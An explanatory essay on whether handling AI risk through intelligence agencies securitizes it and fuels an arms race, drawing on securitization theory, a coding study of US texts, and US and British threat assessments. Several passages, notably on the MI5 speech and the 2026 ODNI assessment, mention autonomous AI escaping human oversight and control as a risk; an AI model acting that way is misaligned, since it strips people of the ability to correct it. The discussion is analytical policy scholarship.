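# Does Treating AI Risk as an Intelligence Matter Securitize It and Feed an Arms Race?

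## What do "securitization" and "treating AI risk as an intelligence matter" mean?

In October 2026 President Donald Trump put Jay Clayton, his Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating US federal policy on AI (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Giving an issue to intelligence officials can lead to what international relations scholars call securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Scholars developed the theory around war, terrorism and migration, and have since applied it to AI.

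Some people worry that a government that treats AI like a hostile power will resort to secrecy, protect a few favoured companies and race its rivals. Others reply that a danger that could kill a great many people deserves the money and attention that security agencies command, and that ordinary politics has been slow to provide either. Both sides use "securitize" and "intelligence" loosely, and defining these terms changes some of the disagreement.

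### How an issue becomes a security issue

The classic account of securitization is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose approach is known as the Copenhagen School. Older security studies mostly began with material facts, such as who had how many missiles and where. Buzan and his colleagues asked how an issue comes to be treated as a security problem at all, and they looked for the answer in speech. In their view, calling something a security issue is itself an act, just as making a promise is.

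*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) divides the account into five parts before applying it to American talk about AI. The lead-up to the 2003 Iraq war shows them in order. A securitizing actor, someone with enough standing to make the claim, points to an existential threat. In this case, the American and British governments pointed to Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. The threat endangers a referent object, which is whatever supposedly needs protection; the two governments named their own countries and their allies. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim, as the House of Commons accepted it in March 2003. Acceptance opens the way to exceptional measures that a government could not otherwise have got away with, which in Britain's case meant going to war.

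The weapons turned out not to exist, but this makes no difference to the theory. A successful securitization shows that a portrayal persuaded people, not whether the danger was real. Andrej Zwitter and Jaap de Wilde make the same point by comparing terrorism with road traffic. Accidents killed about 150,000 people a year in 56 countries, while terrorist attacks between 1994 and 2004 killed an average of 5,312 a year worldwide, yet governments built a security apparatus around terrorism. So a person can object to securitizing AI and still think the danger is entirely real.

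A securitizing move is the claim alone, and it becomes securitization only if the relevant audience accepts it. The House of Commons also provides an example of a move that had little effect. In May 2019 it approved a motion declaring a climate emergency. Ministers then tightened the national emissions target by amending an existing statute, and nobody suspended any rules. For Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, a successful securitization must win enough support that someone could use the claim to defend emergency measures, even if the government never takes them. By that standard the 2003 vote was a success, while the 2019 vote was a move that the audience approved but then declined to act on.

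The audience depends on what the actor needs. The public can lend moral support, but going to war usually requires approval from a cabinet or legislature, while changing classification rules may require approval from only a few officials. This matters for AI, where sometimes very few people have to approve a decision.

The opening case only partly meets this test. KUNR reports that in September 2026 Clayton called "super intelligence" (Trump's preferred name for AI) a "national security issue" and rejected calls for a pause, arguing that other countries would carry on. He has also said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. These remarks contain a referent object of sorts, America's lead, but make no claim about survival. The measures so far also look unexceptional, since *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026)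 reports that Clayton's task force is concentrating on using current law to make companies behave responsibly. A strict Copenhagen analyst would call this a mild securitizing move and wait to see whether it goes further.

### Security without speeches

The Paris School, a second group of scholars whose best-known member is Didier Bigo, thinks the Copenhagen account focuses on the wrong people. It argues that border guards, police analysts and database managers, rather than ministers giving speeches, decide from day to day what a state treats as dangerous. Migration is a standard case. One official adds a fingerprint check at a crossing, another links visa records to police files, and a contractor sells the ministry software that flags unusual journeys. After some years the state treats every migrant as a possible suspect, without any minister having had to declare migration a threat to the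 nation's existence.

This addition matters a lot for intelligence work, most of which is routine and nearly all of which happens out of sight. A researcher looking for a speaker and an audience will often find neither. One example is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed in June 2026. Section 3(a) requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides after consulting others which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". This gives an intelligence official a formal say in how the state classifies a commercial product, even though nobody gives a speech when a model crosses the threshold and few people outside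 government will know exactly what the threshold is.

The Paris approach has its own weakness. If routine handling by security professionals is enough to securitize an issue, then almost anything an intelligence agency does with it counts, and intelligence attention securitizes AI by definition. A usable standard has to be stricter and should count routine work only when it changes who may decide, who may know, or which options officials are still willing to consider.

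Executive Order 14409 gives a mixed result on that standard, because it moves some knowledge and judgement into the classified world but does not move the power to forbid models. The benchmarks are secret and the NSA's director decides, but developers take part voluntarily. They may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and officials may share their assessments with them. Trump also specified in section 3(c) that nothing in the section authorizes compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

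### Threat, risk and normal politics

So far, an issue can belong either to normal politics or to security. Olaf Corry thought there was a third condition, which he called riskification. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, a 2012 paper on climate change, he argued that talk of risk follows its own logic. He was answering a suggestion, then common among writers on risk, that risk had become the new security and that governments were making exceptional measures permanent to meet hypothetical dangers. Riskification means treating an issue as a set of conditions that could lead to harm and need lasting precaution, whereas a threat is a direct cause of harm, something to defeat or fend off.

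The same river can present a threat, a risk or an ordinary political question. If a hostile neighbour upstream is about to blow up a dam, the people below face a threat, and they will want soldiers. If they live on a flood plain, they face a risk. With nobody to fight, the sensible response is higher embankments, building codes and a safety margin for bad years. How to divide money between embankments and schools is a question for normal politics.

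Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a scheme from Rhinard and colleagues (2024) to compare the three logics by their grammar (how speakers describe the issue), aim (what they want done) and effect (what the description lets a government justify).

| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Something is about to harm a valued object directly and may destroy it | Certain conditions could lead to harm, to an object that people can govern | The issue is one that people can measure, adjust and modify |
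| Aim | Defend the object against an outside danger | Govern better and make the object more resilient | Get the most benefit by trading one good against another |
| Effect | Justifies exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Justifies precaution and safety margins | Justifies compromises with other goods |

The two researchers take explicit language of threat and calls for urgent action in a document as signs of the first logic. They take references to underlying causes, diffuse everyday dangers and familiar kinds of regulation as signs of the second.

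The scheme separates AI issues that usually get lumped together. A foreign service stealing the trained parameters of an American model is a threat in this sense. The possibility that a laboratory trains a system its operators cannot control is a risk. Whether a state should offer tax relief to data centres is ordinary politics. Real documents mix these categories. Executive Order 14409 includes a clearinghouse for finding and patching software vulnerabilities, which is a clear example of risk management, but a few paragraphs earlier Trump addresses a threat when he promises to protect American ingenuity from theft by adversaries.

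Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the middle column "risk-based securitization", which makes both columns kinds of securitization, while Corry gave the middle column a separate name. Corry's choice is better for thinking about arms races. If every appeal to safety margins counts as securitization, then a government that requires incident reports and a government that nationalizes a laboratory are both securitizing, and findings about what securitization causes would be of little use.

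Riskification isn't necessarily benign, because precautions against a standing risk have no natural end date, while emergencies end or people can at least demand that they do. Speakers also shift between riskification and securitization. Officials can monitor a risk for years, then quickly start treating it as a threat once they decide that a particular government is exploiting it. Desecuritization moves an issue from emergency handling back into ordinary politics. The Copenhagen School generally preferred it, arguing that emergencies shut down debate.

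### When the thing to protect is bigger than a state

In most securitizations, the referent object is a nation. In 2009 Buzan and Wæver added macrosecuritization, in which the referent object is larger than a state, such as a civilization or humanity. A macrosecuritization also organizes smaller securitizations beneath it. The Cold War was their leading example. Once people in the West accepted that communism endangered their whole way of life, they saw a strike in one country and a coup in another as parts of a single struggle.

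That example is a reason to doubt that a bigger referent object brings cooperation, since both Cold War blocs spoke for something larger than a state and each identified the other as the danger. Cooperation is more likely when rivals share the referent object and neither of them is the danger. Statements that AI might endanger all of humanity meet those conditions, while equally sweeping statements that AI in authoritarian hands might endanger the free world do not.

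Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that national securitization and macrosecuritization can occur together, but competition between states can undo the coordination needed to address the larger danger. They draw on the work of Nathan Sears, who developed a theory of why great powers so often fail to treat dangers to humanity as security issues.

### What intelligence agencies make, and for whom

An "intelligence matter" is a subject for intelligence agencies, which collect information, much of it information that others want to keep secret. Their analysts use it to write judgements for officials who have decisions to make. Some of these reports are short and daily, like the US president's brief. Others are long estimates on which several agencies must agree or record where they disagree. In a threat assessment, analysts judge what could harm a country. Its readers are presidents, ministers,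 military commanders, diplomats and legislators on oversight committees. The public occasionally sees an unclassified version.

By convention, intelligence analysts describe the world and leave policy to others. Advisers with no policy to defend have less reason to slant their estimates. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence heads the intelligence agencies and serves as the president's principal intelligence adviser, according to Financial Express.

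Threat assessments usually turn on two categories, capability and intent. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer wrote the relation down as a rough formula:

threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer was describing how officials perceive threats, which needn't match how threatening anything is, and nobody measures intent in units. But because he multiplies capability by intent, the perceived threat is close to zero if either one is. Britain has the missiles to destroy American cities, but American officials don't worry about this because Britain has no intent to do so. A small sect may want to bring down a government but have no means of doing it. Capability is also easier to observe than intent. It changes slowly and leaves traces, such as factories, test ranges and orders for chips, while intent is known to only a few people and can change overnight. Analysts therefore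 tend to know more about capability, and they are constantly tempted to infer intent from it, on the assumption that nobody would build something they didn't mean to use.

The formula suits adversary threats, meaning dangers from what a rival state or group may do with AI. It fits badly with shared hazards, meaning dangers that AI poses no matter who builds it, such as accidents or loss of control. If nobody intends a training run to go wrong, intent is zero and so is the product, however many people might die. One could still apply the formula by treating the AI system itself as the adversary, with capabilities and something that functions like intent. That idea isn't silly, but it places the adversary inside a domestic company's data centre, where a foreign-intelligence service doesn't ordinarily look and often has no legal authority to do so.

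### Four things "an intelligence matter" can mean

"Treating AI risk as an intelligence matter" could mean any of four activities, all of which are part of American policy in 2026.

The most traditional form is collecting intelligence on rivals' AI. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave this job to the Director of National Intelligence. Section 4(e) requires the Director to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI technology, how others use it, and foreign AI governance and policies, where these threaten US national security, economic security or "strategic competitiveness". This scope is broad enough that a foreign regulation that hurts American firms could qualify. It covers only foreign AI, however, so the risk of an accident in a California laboratory falls outside it.

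Assessing the hazards of AI systems is a different activity, even when the same people do it. The classified benchmarking under Executive Order 14409 is an example. It tests what a model can do, and the order contains no exemption for American products. Hazard assessment is the meaning closest to riskification, and it is probably what many people who want agencies involved are asking for. The benchmarking is an imperfect example because section 3 covers only cyber capabilities. A powerful tool for breaking into computers is dangerous mainly through the person who uses it, so the benchmarking addresses something between a threat from an adversary and a shared hazard. Testing whether a model would resist its operators' control would fit better.

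Treating AI risk as an intelligence matter also includes counterintelligence, which here means protecting laboratories from spies. In section 4(c) of the memorandum, Trump told several officials, including the intelligence director, to build partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced American AI. One worry he named is malicious distillation, in which an outsider trains a copycat model on the outputs of a better one. The partnerships may include shared threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting staff, and the kind of support the government gives arms manufacturers, a comparison the White House itself makes. Anyone who fears the spread of dangerous models should want laboratories to be secure, but vetting and secrecy also change what kind of institution a laboratory is.

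The last meaning, and the one that made news in October, is that the intelligence chief runs AI policy as well as advising on it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says his task force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. He therefore both assesses the danger and helps write the response. The old reason for keeping those roles apart was that people responsible for a policy find it hard to accept bad news about it.

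Clayton's job title is limited evidence of how he will approach AI. He spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and had led the intelligence agencies for only two months when Trump gave him responsibility for AI as well. Hindustan Times reports that he looks to the risk-management models of that commission and the Federal Reserve, which belong in the middle column of the table. The institutions around him are more mixed. The Justice Department has set up a task force to serve as its point of contact with his, and National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its purpose as guarding American leadership against misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organizations and other lawbreakers, a list that includes only dangers with someone to blame.

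A government can take on some of these four activities without the others. It could test models for hazards inside a civilian institute and have its spies watch foreign laboratories, or it could guard its own laboratories closely and let an economics ministry make policy. An argument against one activity therefore often doesn't apply to another. Clayton's critics, for instance, could want the NSA to keep testing models without contradicting themselves.

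### Arms races and technology races

"Race" is loose in the same way. An arms race is competitive building of military capability by rivals, each responding to the other. The last part of that definition is the part people forget. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, made it explicit between the world wars with a pair of equations, one for each side. For the first side the equation is

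dx/dt = ky − ax + g

where x is the first side's stock of arms and y is its rival's. The constant k measures how strongly the first side reacts to what the rival has, a measures how much the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g stands for grievances that would make it arm in any case. If k is zero, both countries may be arming as fast as they can, for domestic reasons or out of old resentments, and they are still not racing. Two runners who happen to be on the same road don't make a race.

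A technology race is a competition to develop a technology first. The term is broader than "arms race" because it doesn't require armies or governments, and it covers companies that rush out AI models to win customers. In a technology race the reward goes to whoever gets there first, whereas an arms race may have no end, as each side keeps trying to shift the military balance in its favor. A six-month lead matters a great deal in a technology race, but perhaps very little in an arms race if the other side can still retaliate.

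American policy uses the language of both a technology race and an arms race. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that Clayton's task force exists so that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and as promising to improve the lives of all Americans. That is the language of a technology race, and it would fit a commercial policy. In the June memorandum, Trump instead speaks of "technical overmatch" and a lasting advantage over all adversaries, and he asks for faster use of AI in warfare and intelligence. The memorandum's wording can't settle whether this amounts to an arms race, because that depends on k, that is, on whether American and Chinese decisions respond to each other.

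Companies would race to develop AI even without intelligence agencies. The claim that intelligence attention feeds a race must therefore mean that it makes the race faster or less cautious, or adds a military contest to a commercial one.

### Two questions in one

The title question therefore contains two questions: whether intelligence attention securitizes AI, and whether securitization, where it happens, feeds an arms race. Even if the answer to the first is yes, the answer to the second may be no.

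The first link fails if agencies study AI closely but the issue stays in the middle column of the table, as a standing risk that officials measure and manage. Of the four activities, collecting intelligence on rivals is more likely to support this link than testing models, because it is more or less designed to identify adversary threats, while testing need not do so. The second link fails if securitization leads to restraint. A government that had truly accepted AI as a threat to everybody's survival might slow its own companies down, which would be an exceptional measure. Rivalry between the United States and China could also be driving both the intelligence attention and the race. The two would then rise together even if neither affected the other, so simple before-and-after comparisons could mislead.

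## How do intelligence agencies, governments and researchers describe the danger from AI?

If intelligence attention securitizes AI, people in intelligence agencies should name an enemy more often than scientists or civilian ministries do when they describe the danger, and should focus more on protecting the nation than humanity. Much of what these people write is public, so this prediction can be checked.

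### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 American texts by government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, and journalists. They searched the websites of executive departments, such as State and Homeland Security, for government documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. The scientific and technical texts were statements by scientific organizations, think tanks and a few influential individuals. The journalism came from CNN and the New York Times, but they report almost no findings from it.

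They then coded the texts, marking passages with labels such as "threat" or "regulation" and counting the labels. They drew an initial list from securitization theory and added more labels after a first reading, for a total of thirty. "Security" was the most common (1,367 times), followed by "risk" (1,135). Less frequent labels included "militarization" (575), "regulation" (457), "threat" (383) and "adversary" (255). They also counted how often two labels occurred together.

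| | Risk | Threat | Catastrophic | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |

The researchers used "risk" about three times as often as "threat" overall, so a label with no leaning either way should appear with "risk" about three times as often as with "threat". "Regulation" appears with "risk" more than nine times as often, while for "security" the ratio is only 1.6. Talk of rules therefore goes with talk of risk, while talk of security leans towards threats. "Militarization" is close to neutral on this measure, but it often appears with "adversary" and never appears with "catastrophic" in these 25 texts.

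The table mixes officials with scientists, so it can't show that the government itself has two ways of talking about AI. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also compare individual documents, mainly the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress set up to advise it and the president, and President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In the commission's report, "militarization" makes up 10.67% of all codings and "regulation" 3.34%, and the commissioners mention China 696 times. In Biden's order, "militarization" makes up 1.60% of codings, "regulation" 20.32% and "risk" 42.24%.

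That last number sounds more hostile than it is, because it counts mentions of China whether or not the researchers labeled them "adversary". It is more than twice the number of times they used that label in the whole collection, so they evidently didn't regard most mentions of China as talk about an enemy.

They also place Biden's order outside normal politics, because he lists dangers to national security among his reasons for acting. He wants to protect the nation, but through precaution. Only two of the 25 texts had no security language of either kind. One was a September 2024 State Department text from an event on AI and sustainable development.

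### Which report did they code?

The commission published an interim report in 2019 and a final one in 2021. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells date their text to 2019, and their bibliography lists NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019). But their count of 696 mentions of China seems too high for that report, which has 96 pages and would need more than seven mentions on every page. Roughly the first tenth of the text contains six, and at that rate the whole report would contain fewer than 70. A later section covers America's entanglement with China, but it is unlikely to contain the other 600.

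NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) has 751 pages, so 696 mentions would be slightly less than one per page, which is plausible. The two researchers most likely coded the final report but cited the interim one, though a count can't prove it.

The distinction matters because the two reports have different purposes. In 2019 the commissioners wrote that they were not yet ready to make final recommendations. One of their seven principles was that security officials and AI ethicists had much in common, since everyone wants safe and reliable systems. By contrast, NSCAI presents the final report as a strategy for "winning the AI era".

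The date also matters for Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's suggestion that threat language might follow the party in power. Most of the threat-based documents in their study date from Donald Trump's first term, and risk-based ones were more common under Biden. But the bipartisan commission published its final report in March 2021, a few weeks after Biden took office. If they coded that report, their clearest example of threat language does not fit this pattern neatly. They call the partisan explanation inconclusive anyway, noting that Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government mostly treats the dangers as risks.

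### When scientists describe the danger

Most of the scientific and technical texts describe AI as a danger to humanity rather than to the United States. The best known is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Others came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In their 2024 Beijing statement, the participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and argued that technical research and international governance together could reduce most of the danger.

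Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class both the CAIS sentence and the IDAIS statements as macrosecuritization, but they call the CAIS sentence threat-based and the IDAIS statements risk-based. The distinction is hard to draw. The CAIS signatories speak of extinction, and their comparison with nuclear war suggests drastic action. But they also use the word "risk", call for "mitigating" it, and name no enemy or exceptional measure, all of which would count as risk-based under the researchers' own scheme.

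The IDAIS classification has the opposite problem. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say the IDAIS scientists didn't invoke extraordinary measures, but the scientists' 2023 Oxford statement recommended mandatory registration of models above a certain capability. Elsewhere in the article, the two researchers say that a system for registering, monitoring and controlling all such models would probably require securitization first. Registration alone is a milder step in the same direction.

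The finding about humanity doesn't depend on these labels and looks solid. The reason scientists write this way is less clear. The researchers credit the scientists' expertise and their view of AI as a global danger. Another possible explanation for the IDAIS statements is more mundane, as Chinese and Western scientists could hardly sign a joint text that names China or the West as the threat.

The researchers also found two exceptions to the pattern: an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Project 2025, a policy agenda that conservative think tanks compiled. Both treat China as the danger. Project 2025 is an odd fit for a scientific and technical group, and moving it to a group of its own would make the scientists look even more uniform.

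### What the counts can't tell us

The study has a selection problem that a larger collection wouldn't fix. The researchers looked for government documents that already discussed AI in connection with security, risk or threats. This makes sense for studying how security talk varies, but it can't show how much of the government's talk about AI is security talk. A ministry that published fifty papers on AI procurement and one on AI threats would look, in this collection, like a ministry worried about threats. The researchers also report no test of whether a second reader would have applied the thirty labels in the same way. That is a real gap for a label like "control", which could cover both export controls and human control of a machine.

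Another difficulty is that the counts may mostly reflect what the writers were asked to write about. The highest figure for "militarization" that the researchers quote, 43.7%, comes from *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service. The Service prepares background papers for members of Congress and is not a military or intelligence body. An analyst describing how armies use AI will naturally mention armies a lot, whether or not she wants them in charge of it.

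The same goes for the main contrast. Congress told the commission to consider how AI could serve the "national security and defense needs of the United States", so the commissioners wrote about defence. Biden was instructing federal agencies, many of which make rules, so he wrote about rules. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells rightly argue that institutional mandates shape how each body talks. But one could have guessed most of the contrast from the mandates alone, which leaves little for securitization theory to explain. The timing also complicates the comparison, because OpenAI released ChatGPT between the commission's reports and Biden's order, and nearly everyone in Washington talked about AI differently after that.

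The researchers also didn't measure what effect any of these texts had, such as changes in laws, budgets or secrecy orders. They conclude that managing AI as a risk leads to more cooperative policy in the long run than treating it as a threat. They may well be right, but they base that conclusion on earlier theory and on examples such as the history of biological weapons. The 25 texts can't support it because they show only how people talked about AI.

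For the question about intelligence agencies there is a simpler limitation. None of the texts the researchers discuss by name comes from one.

### The American threat assessments

American intelligence agencies publish a yearly report on worldwide threats to US national security. The Intelligence Authorization Act for 2021 requires the report, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues it on behalf of all the agencies. Because the law sets the subject in advance, the analysts write about threats to the United States, whatever they think of AI.

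ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) arranged threats "by actor or perpetrator", starting with criminals and terrorists and moving on to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It discussed AI in the chapters on countries. It said China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, and that China's army probably plans to use language models to create fake news and imitate people. It also reported that pro-China accounts had already used AI-generated news anchors to stir up Americans over immigration and abortion, and that Russia was using AI for deepfakes and for defence against drones.

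All these passages describe AI as a tool of foreign actors, and so as a threat from adversaries. The format made this hard to avoid, because a report that lists perpetrators has no natural place for accidents. The analysts also ask for little action. They make only the predictable request for a strong intelligence response to the threats in the report as a whole.

ODNI released the next year's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) on March 18, 2026, seven months before Trump put the office's new director in charge of AI policy. Instead of listing perpetrators, it begins with threats to the homeland and then proceeds by type of threat and by region. AI now has its own section, about a page long, in a chapter on technology. Near the start of that section, the analysts call it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines" and of the ways people use AI,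 a point that would not have fit in a list of perpetrators. They also say that military and intelligence uses of AI carry risks, and that careful engineering should reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them widely.

This intelligence product describes a shared hazard for which no foreign actor is to blame, and it calls for precaution rather than defence against an enemy. The word "essential" is unusually direct for analysts who normally leave policy to others.

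These two sentences support only limited conclusions. The warning about autonomy concerns the government's own uses of AI on battlefields and in analysis, so it is narrower than the fear that a laboratory might lose control of a powerful model. The analysts also give readers much more guidance on what to watch for in China than in AI systems themselves. They give China's aim, a date (2030) and a list of means, including talent, data, government money and partnerships abroad, but they don't say how likely people are to lose control of AI, or when or how it might happen.

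Right after the sentence about human control, the analysts turn to rivalry, writing that leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage". Some readers took that as the main message. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, saw a shift towards treating technological rivalry as geopolitical competition, and expected it to put pressure on the government to reconsider its research cuts and its investment in AI and chips. Her three-point summary omits human control. She is only one reader, but the omission is understandable because the analysts wrote so little about it.

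Others have overstated how alarmed the analysts were. The headline of Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), for example, suggests that AI is near the top of their list. AI did gain prominence, but it isn't among the analysts' top concerns for the homeland, which are organized crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. In their foreword, the analysts also caution against thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States, which is close to the opposite of a securitizing move. Defense One also points out that they skipped disinformation, so at least one hostile use of AI featured in 2025 received less attention in 2026.

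The analysts also described their own country as a cause of other countries' behaviour, which critics of threat assessments don't usually expect. America's lead in AI, they wrote, "is driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems of their own". In the chapter on space, they go further and say that making American satellites safer and more capable will create a "security dilemma" for competitors, in which one state's steps for its own safety make others feel less safe and provoke a response. They probably expect those competitors to develop new weapons as a result. They don't apply the term to AI, although their sentence about America's lead describes part of the same idea, that one state's actions provoke a response from others. An assessment that treats other states as adversaries can therefore still recognise that its own country's actions influence theirs.

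Military intelligence had described the danger more vaguely. According to HSToday's *DIA Releases 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment*, the Defense Intelligence Agency opened its 2025 report by naming AI among several technologies, from biotechnology to drones, that are "rapidly transforming the nature of conflict". Here AI is a change in the conditions under which everyone fights, rather than an enemy's plan or a potential accident.

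### MI5 and the machine that means no harm

The clearest departure from adversary framing came in the annual public threat speech given in October 2025 by Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. He gave the conventional warnings that terrorists were using AI for propaganda and to scout targets, and that hostile states were using it to interfere in elections and sharpen their cyberattacks. But he then discussed future risks from autonomous AI systems that might escape human oversight and control.

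McCallum said that he wasn't predicting a Hollywood plot and that he was on the whole optimistic about technology. He also said that AI might never mean us any harm, but that it would still be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. The old formula for threat multiplies capability by intent. McCallum, whose service has spent more than a century looking for people with bad intentions, was conceding that the danger could be real even if intent were zero.

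He still wanted to protect Britain. A machine that escapes control would endanger other countries too, but a security service is responsible for its own country. He suggested only that MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the government's AI Security Institute should think now about what defending the country might require in a few years. He didn't ask for new powers or call for a race, and the AI Security Institute is a civilian body that tests models. In securitization theory, this is much closer to riskification than to a securitizing move.

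One possible reason that MI5 raised this danger, rather than the American agencies, is that it works at home. A service that looks for dangers inside the country, whoever causes them, can more easily imagine one in a domestic data centre than a service that mostly watches foreigners. Another possible reason is that McCallum was giving his own speech, while the American assessment has to satisfy all the agencies that contribute to it, so an unusual worry is more likely to be cut to a sentence. Both explanations are guesses from a single case, and McCallum may simply have been more interested in the subject than his counterparts.

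### Does it matter who writes?

On this evidence, intelligence agencies tend to describe the danger from AI in terms of adversaries, but the tendency is not very strong. The 2025 assessment fits this pattern well, and the 2026 assessment mostly does, except for a brief passage about human control. McCallum's speech fits the pattern in its first half but contradicts it in the second. This is a small set of texts, all written for the public, and the classified versions could be quite different. The agencies are more consistent in their referent object, which is always their own nation, even when the danger they describe would threaten everybody.

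People outside intelligence agencies also describe AI as a contest with an adversary. The NSCAI's chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and its commissioners included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. A few had worked close to the intelligence world, but most had not. In 2019 they wrote that AI developments "cannot be separated from the emerging strategic competition with China", a stronger statement of rivalry than anything in the AI section of the 2026 assessment. Project 2025, another example of this framing, came from think tanks. If intelligence officials had never written about AI, many people in Washington would still have described it as a contest with China.

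The question an author has to answer predicts how they describe the danger better than their profession does. When a legislature asks about foreign threats to the United States, intelligence officers and software executives alike write about foreign threats, while scientists from several countries who meet to discuss what could go wrong with AI write about dangers to humanity. The agencies' texts support this. When analysts sorted dangers by perpetrator, they covered AI in the chapters on hostile states. In the 2026 edition, they sorted dangers mostly by type and added a line about keeping humans in control. The new arrangement may not have caused the addition, but it gave the analysts a place for it.

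## By what steps could a threat assessment feed an arms race?

The analysts who write a threat assessment don't buy weapons or fund laboratories. If their work feeds an arms race, it does so through other people, some of them in a rival's capital. Critics of the intelligence approach rarely spell out how, but their argument needs something like these six steps:

1. Governments tell agencies to watch adversaries, so analysts report AI as something a rival may use.
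2. Missing a threat costs analysts more than overstating one, so they lean towards alarm when they are unsure.
3. Classification keeps outsiders from correcting them.
4. Leaders, and people who want bigger budgets, quote the alarming parts.
5. The rival sees the resulting policy and takes it as hostile.
6. The rival responds, and the analysts treat its response as proof that they were right.

The last step leads back to the first, forming a loop. This can happen even when the analysts are right, because a rival can also react badly to policies based on an accurate assessment. Bias and secrecy aren't necessary, but they make the loop more likely to start and harder to stop.

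### What the analysts write

Trump's June memorandum gave American agencies an assignment of this kind by telling the intelligence director to prioritise foreign AI. Clayton, as Trump's nominee in July, said the agencies must sharpen their focus on AI and China's economic challenge, according to IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (2026). Frudd's *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (2026) reports that in October he told CNBC that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all had significant technical capability and that "We need to stay ahead of them". He listed these countries for their capability and assumed their intent.

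But officials looking for threats don't believe every story about one. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) One intelligence official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

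The idea that analysts lean towards alarm rests on what different mistakes cost them. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a probability p that a rival has a secret AI programme. If she stays quiet and the programme exists, she pays a cost M for the miss. If she warns and it doesn't exist, she pays a cost F for the false alarm. She does better by warning whenever

pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F/(F + M)

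If a missed threat would hurt an analyst nine times as much as a false alarm, she should warn whenever she thinks the threat's probability is above 10%, and most of her warnings near that threshold will be wrong. These warnings are fine as long as her readers know she means 10%, since a country may also lose more from a nasty surprise than from an unnecessary precaution. They become a problem when "we can't rule it out" turns into "they are building it" by the time it reaches the president. Her interests can also differ from the country's, because a false alarm may provoke a rival, and nobody is likely to blame her for that.

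The ratio of M to F also changes. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American analysts had strong reason to fear missing a threat. After Iraq's weapons turned out not to exist, an official commission found that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about them, and analysts had reason to fear false alarms too. The restrained foreword to the 2026 assessment doesn't seem to be written by people who worry only about misses. The bias is plausible, but testing it would mean comparing many estimates with what rivals turned out to have, which can only be done years later.

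Estimates of a rival's AI could easily be biased in either direction. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measures of its capabilities are imprecise. In Richardson's equation, overstating the rival's arms by a fifth has the same effect on the race as raising k, the strength of the reaction, by a fifth.

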